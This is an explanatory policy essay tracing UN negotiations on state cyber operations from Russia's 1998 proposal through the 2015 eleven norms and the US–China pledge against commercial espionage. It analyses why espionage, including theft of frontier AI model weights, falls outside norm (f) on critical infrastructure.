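# UN cyber norms, critical infrastructure and peacetime espionage, and whether frontier AI developers could be protected

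## Background: UN talks on state hacking from 1998 to 2014

Since 1998, the United Nations has discussed how states may use computer networks against one another. The best-known result is a list of eleven voluntary norms that experts from 20 countries agreed on in 2015. Under norm (f), a state should not use digital means to intentionally damage critical infrastructure or to impair the services it provides to the public. None of the eleven norms mentions espionage. A government that hacks into the network of a rival's power grid operator therefore breaks a UN norm if it switches off the grid, but not if it only copies the operator's files, even if those files explain how to switch the grid off.

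The same division affects frontier AI developers, the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI models of their time. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, the originals stay in place and keep working, so the theft is more like the copied files than the blackout.

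### Norms, expert groups and intrusions

A rule of international law, whether from a treaty or from custom, binds the states it covers, and a state that breaks it has to stop and make good the harm. Norms in the UN's sense create no such duty. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015), which contains the eleven norms, describes norms as expectations of the international community that let other governments judge what a state is doing and what it intends. It adds that norms are not meant to restrict anything international law otherwise allows. A state that ignores a norm can expect protests and perhaps colder relations, but it incurs no legal liability unless the same act also breaks a rule of international law.

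*Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict* (Healey and Maurer, 2016) points out that scholars use the word "norm" differently from UN diplomats. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein defined norms as collective expectations about the proper behaviour of actors with a given identity, so a law that everyone ignores is not a norm. UN diplomats write a norm down first and hope that states will follow it. If states do so for many years, the practice may become customary law. The existence of a UN norm is therefore not evidence that states already follow it.

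Most of the drafting took place in Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), small panels of experts appointed by governments. Six GGEs worked on digital security between 2004 and 2021, growing from 15 members to 25. They worked under the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. According to *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020), GGEs meet behind closed doors, with no published summaries, and include all five permanent members of the Security Council. Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs) are open to every UN member state. Two met, in 2019–2021 and 2021–2025, and were succeeded by a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, with its first substantive meeting in July 2026.

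GGEs and OEWGs report by consensus, so a text goes forward only if no member objects. The reports carry weight because the United States, Russia and China have all accepted every sentence, but each of those countries can also veto any sentence about what its own intelligence services do. They seldom had to, because member states had decided that espionage and data privacy lay outside the First Committee's business, and Ruhl and colleagues note that the GGEs did not focus on either.

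Critical infrastructure means the systems that a state has designated as essential to society, such as power, water, health care and telecommunications. States have no common list of these systems. The 2015 experts only encouraged governments to share voluntarily which categories they consider critical. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) recounts that some delegations in the second OEWG proposed to define the term's scope, but others resisted.

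The remaining terms describe what an intruder does once inside. Cyber espionage is the secret copying of information from another party's computer systems without disrupting them. Sabotage is damaging a system or stopping it from working. Pre-positioning is gaining and keeping access to a system in peacetime so as to be able to disrupt it later. Suppose a hacker steals an engineer's password, logs in to a grid operator's network and gives himself an administrator's rights. He can now copy the network diagrams and leave. He can install a hidden way back in and wait for a crisis. Or he can send the commands that open the circuit breakers. Up to the moment when he sends them, the operator's security staff may see much the same traces in every case, and the diagrams are as useful to a saboteur as to an analyst. Diplomats knew of the difficulty early. At a UN meeting in Geneva in August 1999,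 which UNIDIR's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (1999) summarises, participants accepted that it can be hard to tell one kind of malicious activity from another in a short time. (UNIDIR is the UN's own institute for disarmament research.)

Commercial espionage is state-backed theft of business secrets to give the state's own companies an advantage. It has a separate history from other kinds of spying, and the United States and China promised each other in 2015 not to engage in it.

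### Russia's proposal of 1998

The talks began with the *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 1998), in which Russia's ambassador to the UN forwarded a warning from his foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, about "information weapons" whose destructive effect might compare with that of weapons of mass destruction. Ivanov defined "information wars" as actions by which one country damages the information resources and systems of another while protecting its own. That definition requires damage, so copying information does not meet it. The draft resolution attached to the letter was broader. It would have asked governments for their views on any "hostile or unsanctioned use" of information systems, a phrase broad enough to include espionage, and on whether to develop legal regimes prohibiting the development, production or use of particularly dangerous information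 weapons.

The prohibition was dropped that autumn. In October, Russia introduced a text in the First Committee that asked governments whether to develop legal regimes to secure global information systems and combat crime, according to a United Nations (1998) press release. The General Assembly adopted a revised version on 4 December as resolution 53/70, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999). This version replaced the legal regimes with "international principles" and no longer mentioned information weapons. The Assembly also asked governments how to define basic notions, including "unauthorized interference with or misuse of" information systems. That phrase could also cover spying, though the Assembly asked only for their views on its meaning. UNODA's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet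 from the UN's disarmament office, records that the resolution was adopted without a vote.

Accounts differ on what Russia wanted. UNIDIR's *The United Nations, Cyberspace and International Peace and Security* (2017) traces the initiative to the 1991 Gulf War, which had shown how far ahead American military technology was, and to Western doctrines of "information dominance". In 2000 Russia then proposed principles that could have become a treaty or a code of conduct outlawing information weapons. Healey and Maurer quote the political scientist Ronald Deibert, who thought the arms-control language was disingenuous. He believed Russia hoped to constrain American superiority and to stop the United States from supporting dissidents who organised online. Ivanov's 1998 letter gives some support to both accounts, because he warned of a new arms race and also counted non-interference in internal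 affairs among the principles under threat.

Western governments had several objections. The Russian texts dealt with information itself, so a regime built on them might have covered the content of messages as well as the safety of networks, with consequences for free speech. Russia also gave the leading role to governments and left out the companies and technical bodies that run the internet. Finally, a debate on information weapons would have drawn attention to secret capabilities, which no state with a technologically advanced military was willing to do at the time, according to UNIDIR's 2017 history.

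The summary of the Geneva meeting says with unusual frankness that a small number of major powers had built up the means for information operations and objected to limits on them. They wanted to stay free to conduct these operations while making sure that nobody could do the same to them. More than 60 participants from over 40 countries attended. One scheme they discussed divided the problem into new military technology, propaganda, and the protection of critical infrastructure, with no separate heading for intelligence collection. This omission looks much like the one in the final list of eleven norms, which came 16 years later.

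The United States preferred to talk about defence. Michele Markoff, the American expert in the early GGEs, told Healey and Maurer that her government considered good protection a better answer than constraints on offensive technology. It promoted its own series of General Assembly resolutions on a "culture of cybersecurity" and for about a decade paid little attention to Russia's.

### The groups of 2004, 2009 and 2012

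The first GGE, which had 15 members and a Russian chairman, Andrey Krutskikh, met three times between July 2004 and July 2005 but did not reach consensus on a report. Its official record, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005), consists of a page of procedure and a list of names, and the only explanation it gives for the lack of consensus is "the complexity of the issues involved". In *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues* (2021), Tiirmaa-Klaar, who later served as Estonia's expert in the sixth group, blames disagreement among the permanent members of the Security Council over the report's direction, and a general lack of interest. She writes that before 2007 most governments regarded cybersecurity as a job for the IT department.

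Cyberattacks on Estonia and Georgia changed that. In spring 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, waves of junk traffic hit its banks, news sites and government pages for three weeks. At one point the country had to limit its connection to the outside world. Similar attacks accompanied the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. A second GGE convened in November 2009, again with 15 experts under Krutskikh. By then the new Obama administration was also seeking better relations with Moscow, and in July 2010 the group reached the first consensus.

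Its report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2010), is short. According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, the experts allegedly discarded a longer draft at the last minute. In the section on threats, they noted increased reporting that states were developing digital technology "as instruments of warfare and intelligence, and for political purposes". They also listed the theft of information among the motives for disruptive activity online. The first text on which the major powers agreed therefore named intelligence as part of the problem, but none of its recommendations deals with spying. The experts did recommend further dialogue on norms to reduce collective risk and "protect critical national and international infrastructure". This focus on infrastructure, without any restriction on espionage, anticipated the limit that states would accept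 five years later.

The third group, with 15 members and an Australian chair, Deborah Stokes, met from August 2012 to June 2013. In its report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2013), the experts agreed for the first time that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do with digital technology. They also agreed that the principles flowing from state sovereignty apply, but left what this means in practice for later study. They only took note of a draft code of conduct from China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, which Western governments opposed because they feared it would legitimise censorship.

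The threat section of the 2013 report is slightly shorter than that of the 2010 report and vaguer about states. It describes malicious use, disruptive activities and "sophisticated malicious tools and techniques", which states or others might develop. It mentions neither intelligence nor warfare. The 2015 report mentions military purposes again, but not intelligence.

| Report | State purposes named in the threat section | Theft of information |
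|---|---|---|
| 2010 | "warfare and intelligence, and for political purposes" | Listed as a motive |
| 2013 | None | Not mentioned |
| 2015 | "military purposes" | Not mentioned |

Persi Paoli and colleagues write that the 2013 group carried forward all the threats that its predecessor had highlighted, but the 2013 report dropped the word "intelligence". Because the meetings were closed, there is no public record of who wanted the word removed or whether anyone objected. The change to the 2013 text is very unlikely to have been a response to Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked files of the US National Security Agency, because the first newspaper stories based on his documents appeared on 5 June 2013, in the middle of the group's last week of meetings. A general wish to avoid pointing at governments could explain the 2013 text, which also dropped warfare, but not why intelligence was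 still missing in 2015, when the experts were willing to write about armies again. The decision that espionage was not the First Committee's business fits both years better, though this is an inference.

### The Snowden disclosures and resolution 68/167

The dispute over American surveillance reached the UN as a human rights issue, through the Third Committee, which deals with social, humanitarian and cultural questions. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, cancelled a state visit to Washington after reports that the United States had eavesdropped on her. Similar reports about the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, followed. Brazil and Germany then presented a draft resolution to the committee. *Brazil, Germany debut UN Web privacy resolution* (Spielmann, 2013) reported that the draft named no country as an offender.

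That choice turned a complaint about one government spying on the leaders of others into a text on the privacy of individuals under article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Only human beings hold that right, so it does little to protect a ministry or a company whose files a foreign service has copied.

The two countries asked for a lot within those bounds. Their draft, the United Nations' *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2013), would have had the Assembly express deep concern at "human rights violations and abuses" that may result from surveillance, including surveillance abroad and, in particular, mass surveillance. The Assembly would also have called on states to end violations of privacy, review their surveillance laws and set up independent oversight. It would have asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights for two reports, the second in 2015,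 to work out principles and standards for surveillance and for "other intelligence technologies" that may violate privacy.

The United States publicly supported the resolution but privately worked to narrow it. Just Security's *The New US “Red Line”* discusses a leaked American negotiating memo in which the primary objective was to remove any suggestion that states owe a duty of privacy to people outside their territory. Had that succeeded, the resolution would have offered no protection against the foreign surveillance that had prompted it.

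The Americans and their allies got some of the draft weakened in the final text, the United Nations' *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014). It replaced "violations and abuses" with the "negative impact" that surveillance may have on the enjoyment of human rights. It called privacy "important" for free expression, where the draft had called it an essential requirement. States that already had oversight bodies could maintain them, and those bodies had to ensure transparency only "as appropriate". The final text asked the High Commissioner for one report, with no instruction to develop standards, and dropped the phrase about intelligence technologies. It kept the words "extraterritorial surveillance" and the calls to end violations and to review the law on mass surveillance.

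Campaigners judged the outcome differently. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2013), which publicised a coalition letter, said the draft had emerged "relatively undamaged" from the efforts of the United States and its closest intelligence partners, despite a compromise over mass surveillance abroad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the result a small victory but complained that the Americans had removed a sentence explicitly defining mass surveillance as a human rights violation. In fact, the draft of 1 November had referred only to violations that *may* result from surveillance. Human Rights Watch's assessment seems more accurate on the substance, because the United States failed to achieve its main aim and mostly won softer language in a non-binding resolution.

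When the Third Committee approved the text without a vote on 26 November, several delegations raised state sovereignty. The United Nations' meeting record, *Third Committee Approves Text Titled ‘Right to Privacy in the Digital Age’* (2013), reports that Indonesia called extraterritorial surveillance a violation of international law and the UN Charter. North Korea condemned espionage against heads of state as an infringement of sovereignty, and Bolivia also linked privacy to sovereignty. The resolution included none of these points. The American delegate spoke about human rights activists' need to use online tools freely.

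The General Assembly adopted resolution 68/167 by consensus on 18 December 2013. UN News (2013) reported that the Assembly had affirmed for the first time that people have the same rights online as offline. The German Federal Foreign Office's *German Brazilian resolution on internet privacy adopted* overstates this as a first for the UN as a whole, because the Human Rights Council, another UN body, had already dealt with human rights online, as Sweden and Britain both reminded the committee. Grigsby (2014) found that a second resolution, a year later, was much the same in substance, apart from additions such as a reference to metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, which can reveal personal information. The second resolution had more than 35 co-sponsors, including Russia and Cuba, neither of which was known for protecting privacy online.

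Meanwhile Russia had secured a fourth GGE, with 20 members, which first met in July 2014. Healey and Maurer recall that the Snowden affair seemed likely to prevent any significant agreement there, but it did not. The new group cited both privacy resolutions in norm (e), on respect for human rights. That citation is the only direct trace of the affair in the group's eleven norms.

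## 2015: what the eleven norms protect and what they leave out

### The negotiation

The fourth GGE met for a total of four weeks, in New York in July 2014, Geneva in January 2015, and New York again in April and June 2015. Its 20 experts came from Belarus, Brazil, China, Colombia, Egypt, Estonia, France, Germany, Ghana, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Brazilian diplomat Carlos Luís Dantas Coutinho Perez chaired the group. Michele Markoff represented the United States, and Andrey Krutskikh, who had chaired the first two groups, represented Russia. Two of the members, Brazil and Germany, had sponsored the privacy resolution. According to Just Security in July 2015, agreement on anything among such a group was a significant diplomatic victory.

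The Americans brought a new idea, norms for peacetime. Markoff (2016), in *An Overview of the Identification of Norms in the GGE*, credits it to a remark by her Chinese and Russian colleagues that most of what states do in cyberspace happens in peacetime and probably always will. Some international law applies in peacetime, including human rights law and the rules on when a state is responsible for a wrong. But the remark made her wonder whether states could agree on further, voluntary restraints.

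In early 2015 an interagency group in Washington adopted four such norms as official policy, according to Marks's Politico article *U.N. body agrees to U.S. norms in cyberspace* (2015). Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, presented them to a Senate subcommittee on 14 May. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing transcript, *Cybersecurity* (2015), gives their full wording. States should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, stop each other's computer emergency teams from responding to incidents, or steal intellectual property to give their own companies an advantage. They should also help other states investigate cybercrime and stop malicious activity coming from their own territory. Secretary of State John Kerry outlined similar principles in Seoul four days after the hearing. Painter (2016) told the Senate a year later that the United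 States had been the first state to propose specific peacetime norms, and called them "measures of self-restraint".

According to Tikk and Kerttunen's *Parabasis* (2018), Russia had wanted a new legal instrument since 1998. (Eneken Tikk advised the Estonian expert in the 2014–15 group.) In January 2015 Russia and China, together with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, sent the UN a new version of their code of conduct. *UN GGE makes another step forward* (2015), by the Russian think tank PIR Center, reports that participants in a global conference on cyberspace that April mostly disapproved of the idea of a treaty. The experts took note of the code in one sentence of their report but did not adopt it.

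Russia and China had more success keeping language out of the report. The United States wanted it to mention Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. Russia, China, Pakistan, Malaysia and Belarus refused. James Lewis, an American researcher who assisted the group, told Marks that the Chinese considered cyberspace a "zone of peace" and thought the reference would militarise it. Hackers had also taken millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, and American officials were anonymously blaming China. Lewis suspected that the Chinese had an unspoken worry that a text on self-defence might help Washington justify striking back. The theft was ordinary espionage, and it influenced what the experts would write about self-defence, though they wrote nothing about espionage itself.

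The experts settled on the phrase "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law". According to Just Security's *International Law and the UN GGE Report on Information Security* (2015), Western diplomats read this as a clear reference to Article 51, the only article of the Charter that refers to an inherent right, but other governments could read it differently. Grigsby's *The 2015 GGE Report* (2015) notes that Russia also obtained a late addition, which says that states should substantiate their accusations and that tracing an operation to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. Grigsby thought the United States might have to offer more evidence than it was used to giving.

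### The eleven norms

The group reached consensus on 26 June, the last day of its last session. Paragraph 13 of its report, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), lists the norms and labels each with a letter.

| Norm | What states should do or avoid |
|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to make the use of ICTs more stable and secure, and to prevent harmful practices |
| (b) | After an incident, weigh all the relevant information, including the context and the difficulty of finding the culprit |
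| (c) | Not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| (d) | Consider how best to share information and prosecute criminal and terrorist use |
| (e) | Respect UN resolutions on human rights online and on privacy |
| (f) | Not damage or impair critical infrastructure |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Answer appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure comes under attack |
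| (i) | Keep the supply chain of ICT products trustworthy, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions |
| (j) | Encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share remedies |
| (k) | Not harm the systems of emergency response teams, and not use such teams for malicious activity |

Most of the eleven norms are about cooperation and good practice. Only (c), (f) and (k) are worded plainly as things a state should not do. The first three American proposals survived in some form, as norms (f) and (k) and parts of (d) and (h). Markoff credits other governments with the norm against the spread of malicious tools.

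### Norm (f), condition by condition

Norm (f) applies to a state that conducts an activity or knowingly supports it, so it also covers a government that hires a criminal gang to carry out the activity. The activity must also meet four conditions.

Norm (f) covers only a state's activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law". These words are not in Painter's draft or in the summary at the front of the UN report, where the norm looks like a general ban on damaging infrastructure. There is no public record of who asked for the addition. The Americans described their proposals as norms for peacetime, but the word "peacetime" appears nowhere in the group's report. In a war, a power station that supplies an army can be a lawful target. Without the clause, norm (f) would have seemed to forbid attacks that the law of armed conflict allows, and no military power would have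 accepted that.

Because of the clause, norm (f) forbids nothing that was previously legal. Grigsby similarly complains that the Charter's ban on the use of force already dealt with disruptive and destructive operations. Paul Meyer, a retired Canadian ambassador, is more positive in ICT4Peace's *Another Year, Another GGE?* (2015). He compares norms (f) and (k) to the protection that civilian facilities and first responders have under the laws of war, and welcomes its extension to peacetime. The comparison holds for the choice of targets, but since norm (f) adds no new prohibition, its contribution is mainly political. The United States, Russia and China agreed in writing that attacks on a certain kind of target deserve particular condemnation, and victims can cite that agreement. Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, told Marks that breaches could also help the United States justify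 sanctions.

The second condition is intent. "Intentionally" stands directly before "damages", and it is unclear whether it also applies to "impairs". Suppose a spy's scanning tool accidentally crashes a controller at a waterworks and cuts off the water for a day. The norm would not cover this accident if "intentionally" applies to both verbs, but it might if the word applies only to "damages". The first reading seems better, because the phrase "otherwise impairs" presents damage and impairment as variants of one thing, and the report's summary places the two verbs together after "intentionally".

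Third, the activity must damage the infrastructure or impair its use and operation. The experts did not define "damage" or "impair". A burnt-out transformer is damage by any definition, and wiped hard disks very probably are too. Impairment includes attacks that break nothing, such as flooding a hospital's network with traffic until its staff cannot work, but copying a file neither damages infrastructure nor impairs its use.

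The fourth condition applies only to impairment, which must affect the infrastructure's ability "to provide services to the public". Destroying a transformer therefore counts as damage even if a backup prevents any outage, but freezing a power company's payroll software for an afternoon probably does not meet the condition.

The norm leaves open which targets count as critical infrastructure. Grigsby found sixteen critical sectors on the American list, thirteen on Japan's, ten on Canada's and nine on Germany's. Just Security pointed out that the American list includes casinos and film studios, so by the US definition the Iranian hack of the Las Vegas Sands casino company and North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures were attacks on critical infrastructure. *UN Body Considers International Cyber Norms* (Maurer, 2016) reports that Eviatar Matania, the head of Israel's National Cyber Bureau, complained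 that some countries would define everything as critical. The UN has since suggested examples of sectors, but each government still makes its own choice. The norm could therefore cover a very wide range of targets, though it forbids only a narrow set of acts against them.

### Three steps inside an electricity company

An example makes the conditions easier to follow. In March, a hacker working for a foreign intelligence service uses a stolen password to enter an electricity company's network and copies the network plans. In April, he returns, creates a hidden administrator account and installs a program that does nothing until it receives a signal. The following January, during a diplomatic quarrel, he sends the signal, which opens circuit breakers and cuts power to 200,000 homes.

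| Condition | March: copies plans | April: leaves dormant access | January: cuts supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary to international law | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, barring an exception such as self-defence |
| Intentional | He means to copy, not to harm | He may mean to harm later | Yes |
| Damages or impairs | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Affects services to the public | No | Not yet | Yes |
| **Norm (f) applies** | **No** | **Disputed** | **Yes** |

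The March intrusion falls outside norm (f) because it does not meet the third condition, damage. A new rule against spying would satisfy the first condition, illegality, but would still not bring an intrusion like this one under the norm.

It is harder to say whether the hacker damaged the network in April. On the wording of norm (f) alone, the narrower reading, that he did not, is stronger. Much ordinary spying requires installing software on the victim's machines. If that were damage, the norm would cover a great deal of espionage, which the governments that agreed to it can hardly have intended. The company also delivers as much electricity in May as it did in March. The argument for the broader reading is that the hacker has altered the company's computers without permission, the engineers can no longer trust them, and the company will have to pay to clean them.

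Lewis seems to have reached a similar view. In *UN Norms*, a 2026 article from the British defence think tank RUSI, he suggests a new norm under which states would refrain in peacetime from placing malware on other countries' infrastructure for later use. He would have little reason to propose it if norm (f) plainly covered the April step already. But he presents the idea as a way to make existing Charter commitments more explicit, so he may think that the law applies to dormant access even where the norms do not. He also concedes that attackers would find the restriction inconvenient and that "peacetime" is open to interpretation.

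If the company finds the program in May, its government may be unable to tell spying from preparation for sabotage. Under norm (b), the government should consider the wider context, the problem of attribution and the consequences before it reacts, but at that point there have been few consequences.

The January attack meets every condition unless the attacking state has a legal justification, such as self-defence or a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act meant to press another state to stop its own wrongdoing. In December 2015, six months after the experts finished, hackers attacked the electricity grid in western Ukraine and cut the power for several hours. Maurer called the attack arguably surprising so soon after the group's members had agreed on norm (f). He also noted that operators who have never heard of the norm may not report incidents, and without reports nobody can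 judge whether states are keeping to it.

### Norm (k) and the emergency teams

Emergency response teams, known as CERTs or CSIRTs, help an organisation or country contain a cyberattack and recover from it. Under norm (k), a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity "to harm the information systems" of another state's authorised teams. In return, it should not use its own authorised teams for malicious activity abroad. The two commitments depend on each other because teams in different countries swap technical details about attacks in progress, and they would stop if they suspected their counterparts of working for the attackers.

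The wording is simpler than that of norm (f). It has no clause about international law and no condition about public services, and it covers only one easily identified kind of organisation. The final text protects the teams' computers. The American draft instead dealt with activity intended to prevent national teams from responding to incidents, so it protected their work.

Neither version deals clearly with spying. A foreign service that reads a response team's email can learn which of its own operations the team has discovered and which it has missed. It can then abandon the discovered operations and continue the others. The team's computers still work normally and its staff can still answer calls, but they will catch fewer intruders. "Harm" is a looser word than "damage", and a government could argue that a system has suffered harm once its contents are no longer confidential. The report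 contains no definition that would settle the question.

Meyer saw a different problem in the second half of the norm. Saying that a state should not use its emergency team for malicious activity could imply that all its other agencies are free to engage in it. He doubted that the experts meant this, but he thought that listing particular constraints could make everything else look legitimate, since people tend to infer that whatever a text does not prohibit is allowed. They could infer the same about espionage, because the list does not constrain it by name.

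### Paragraphs 10 and 15

Two short paragraphs on either side of the list affect how all eleven norms work.

Paragraph 10 is the source of the principle that norms do not limit action otherwise consistent with international law. A government accused of breaching a norm therefore has a complete defence if its conduct was lawful. Norm (k) does not mention international law, but paragraph 10 limits it in much the same way as an express clause would. Even if "harm" were read to include loss of confidentiality, the norms would restrain spying only when it also broke international law, and many governments deny that peacetime spying is in itself unlawful.

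The same paragraph describes norms as expectations by which others can judge a state. Taken alone, this would allow governments to criticise lawful conduct as irresponsible, which is what one might expect a voluntary norm to be for. Tikk and Kerttunen read paragraphs 9 and 10 in roughly this way, treating the norms as additional standards that the group did not consider established in international law, although they may derive from it. Norm (f) fits this description badly because, by its own terms, it applies only when a state has already violated a legal obligation. It is an example of the unclear relationship between norms and law, which Tikk and Kerttunen list among the defects of the whole UN process.

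In paragraph 15, a single sentence, the experts wrote that additional norms could be developed over time given the unique attributes of ICTs. They took it almost word for word from the 2013 report. Just Security's article on the law explains that the sentence was part of a compromise in that report. Russia wanted to negotiate new law and the United States considered existing law sufficient, so the 2013 group affirmed existing law and left room for more.

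Each side could still interpret the sentence as it liked. Grigsby reports that Krutskikh soon presented the 2015 norms as a step towards new international law. Markoff, in her speech the following February, talked about further voluntary norms, perhaps one against disrupting the core functions on which the internet relies. The sentence means that the experts did not regard their eleven norms as complete, which leaves room for norms on espionage or on kinds of target missing from the list. It does not oblige any government to propose or discuss any further norm.

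### Evidence that the omission was deliberate

The most important first-hand account comes from Lewis, one of the two people who represented UNIDIR, the 2015 group's consultant. In his RUSI article, he writes that UN negotiations routinely exclude espionage because it is politically too difficult. The GGEs, and later the OEWGs, discussed offensive operations only in general terms and left out privacy and data protection. In his view, this removed the most important threats to peace in cyberspace from the negotiations, which "allowed for agreement" but limited what any agreement could achieve.

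Lewis attributes the exclusion to the major cyber powers, none of which was willing to renounce offensive operations. Because those operations are closely linked to espionage, the powers also refused to discuss espionage. He includes Western governments in this explanation. When Russia and China blocked direct references to the laws of war, he writes, some Western governments were not unhappy, because the deadlock left them free to act.

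Lewis's account looks back over two decades of talks and does not describe a particular conversation in 2015. He also wants the UN to take up espionage now, which gives him a reason to emphasise how thoroughly it avoided the subject before. But evidence from the time supports his account. Maurer wrote in December 2016 that the GGE had not discussed cyber espionage, whether political or economic. Lewis himself told the Senate in 2015, in written answers after the hearing, that anger about American surveillance came more from foreign citizens than from their governments, most of which also spied and many of which had known what the Americans were doing. If that is right, even the aggrieved governments in the group had little desire for a rule that would bind their own intelligence services.

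The fourth American norm, against the theft of trade secrets, is even better evidence because it was already published six weeks before the experts finished, in the same list as the proposals that became norms (f) and (k). The experts therefore had workable wording on one kind of spying, but their report does not include it. The Strategist's *Cyber wrap* (2015), a news digest from an Australian think tank, explains that such a norm seemed better suited to economic forums. In September the United States and China adopted nearly the same wording as a bilateral pledge.

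The omission of the fourth norm, on economic espionage, was deliberate, but who made the decision is less certain. Painter told the senators that the United States had put "several" of its four norms to the group. Just Security inferred that it had submitted only the first three. The Strategist's wording suggests that someone proposed the fourth and that a decision on it followed. If so, Maurer's statement that economic espionage was never discussed is a little too strong. Otherwise, the United States had set the norm aside before the experts could consider it.

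At the Senate hearing, Senator Benjamin Cardin asked whether the United States would accept a standard that could jeopardise its security needs in using the internet to defend itself. Painter replied, "No, not at all", and added that the norms "were very carefully and importantly drafted". Cardin's example was using cyber operations to stop other countries from violating international agreements. He probably had in mind Stuxnet, the malware that manipulated the control systems of Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, so the exchange was about sabotage at least as much as spying. But a government that had drafted its own norms to keep that option open is unlikely to have given up intelligence collection, which it used far more often.

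Tikk and Kerttunen offer a somewhat different explanation. In their view, the GGEs never had a real prospect of dealing with acute questions of hard security and mostly produced routine transparency and cooperation measures in the style of arms control. On this account, nobody needed to bargain over espionage in 2015 because everyone already knew it was not up for negotiation. There is no public record of one expert proposing a norm against political espionage and another rejecting it. That fits their explanation, but it also fits Lewis's, since excluding espionage makes agreement easier whether everyone takes the exclusion for granted or someone has to demand it.

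### Norms that may restrain some spying

The report's norms (e) and (i) and the principle of sovereignty could each restrain some of what intelligence services do.

Under norm (e), states should respect the two privacy resolutions, so a state that collects the private messages of millions of foreigners may be ignoring the norm. At the electricity company, it might protect the customers' records and the engineers' personal emails, but not the network plans, which are not part of anyone's private life. Even where it applies, the norm is rather weak. The digital-rights group Access Now (2015) called the report's statements on rights underwhelming and complained that the report did not mention encryption, which keeps intercepted messages unreadable.

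Norm (i) concerns methods, and says that states should seek to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. A manufacturer might, for example, build a concealed function into a router so that an intelligence service can copy whatever passes through it. A state that orders a harmful hidden function is plainly acting against the norm, but the experts again left "harmful" undefined, so it is unclear whether quiet copying qualifies. The norm also covers the spread of malicious tools, and Meyer noted that a cynic could read this part as asking states only to stop the spread, while they go on developing and using such tools themselves. Even on the strictest reading, norm (i) does not cover a hacker who logs in with a stolen password, as the one in the earlier example did.

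Norm (j) has a similar indirect effect. Intelligence services often break in through software flaws that the makers do not know about, so each flaw that someone reports and the maker repairs leaves them one fewer way in. But under the norm, states need only "encourage" such reporting, so a state can claim to follow it while its own intelligence service keeps flaws secret.

Sovereignty is the more serious candidate, because it is a principle of law and paragraph 10 protects only lawful acts. In the report's section on international law, the experts wrote that states "must observe" sovereignty when they use ICTs, whereas the norms use only "should". The experts did not say whether breaking into a computer on another country's territory violates that country's sovereignty. If it does, the March intrusion was illegal whether or not it damaged anything. Painter told the senators that the United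 States accepted sovereignty in cyberspace "to an extent", and he criticised the Russian and Chinese view of it as absolutist. Lewis thinks that a future norm on espionage could build on the Charter's provisions on sovereignty. But he writes in the same article that both law and state practice accept espionage, and that states violate one another's sovereignty in cyberspace so routinely that they have become used to it.

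## 2015 to 2018: the US–China pledge against commercial espionage

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal business secrets online to help companies compete. Three months earlier, the UN experts had left nearly the same promise out of their eleven norms. James Lewis, in a 2026 RUSI article, calls the agreement the only precedent for an international norm on spying.

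### How the pledge came about

In February 2013, the American security firm Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by Mandiant's later owner, FireEye, US officials had discussed such theft for years, but the Mandiant report made it a public issue. Obama prepared to raise it with Xi at a summit that June, but by then Edward Snowden had begun to reveal America's own hacking, which made it awkward to lecture China.

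The administration dealt with the awkwardness by distinguishing between two kinds of state hacking. According to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021), Washington regarded hacking for commercial gain as irresponsible and hacking for national security as acceptable. On 19 May 2014, the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. But American prosecutors did not always observe the distinction. In August 2014 they charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of data with obvious military value, on Boeing's C-17 transport plane and Lockheed's F-22 and F-35 fighters. He later pleaded guilty.

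In April 2015, Obama signed an order that allowed him to freeze the property of foreign hackers. He said it targeted people who damaged critical infrastructure, disrupted networks, or stole trade secrets or Americans' personal information "for profit".

In the summer of 2015, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps files on US government staff, disclosed two thefts of data from its computers. IAPP's *21.5 Million Breached in Second OPM Hack* put the number of people affected across both at 22.1 million. Most of the data came from background checks for security clearances. OPM first thought the thieves had taken 1.1 million people's fingerprints, but in September it raised the figure to about 5.6 million. Applicants for a clearance must disclose anything that might expose them to blackmail, so the files were very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

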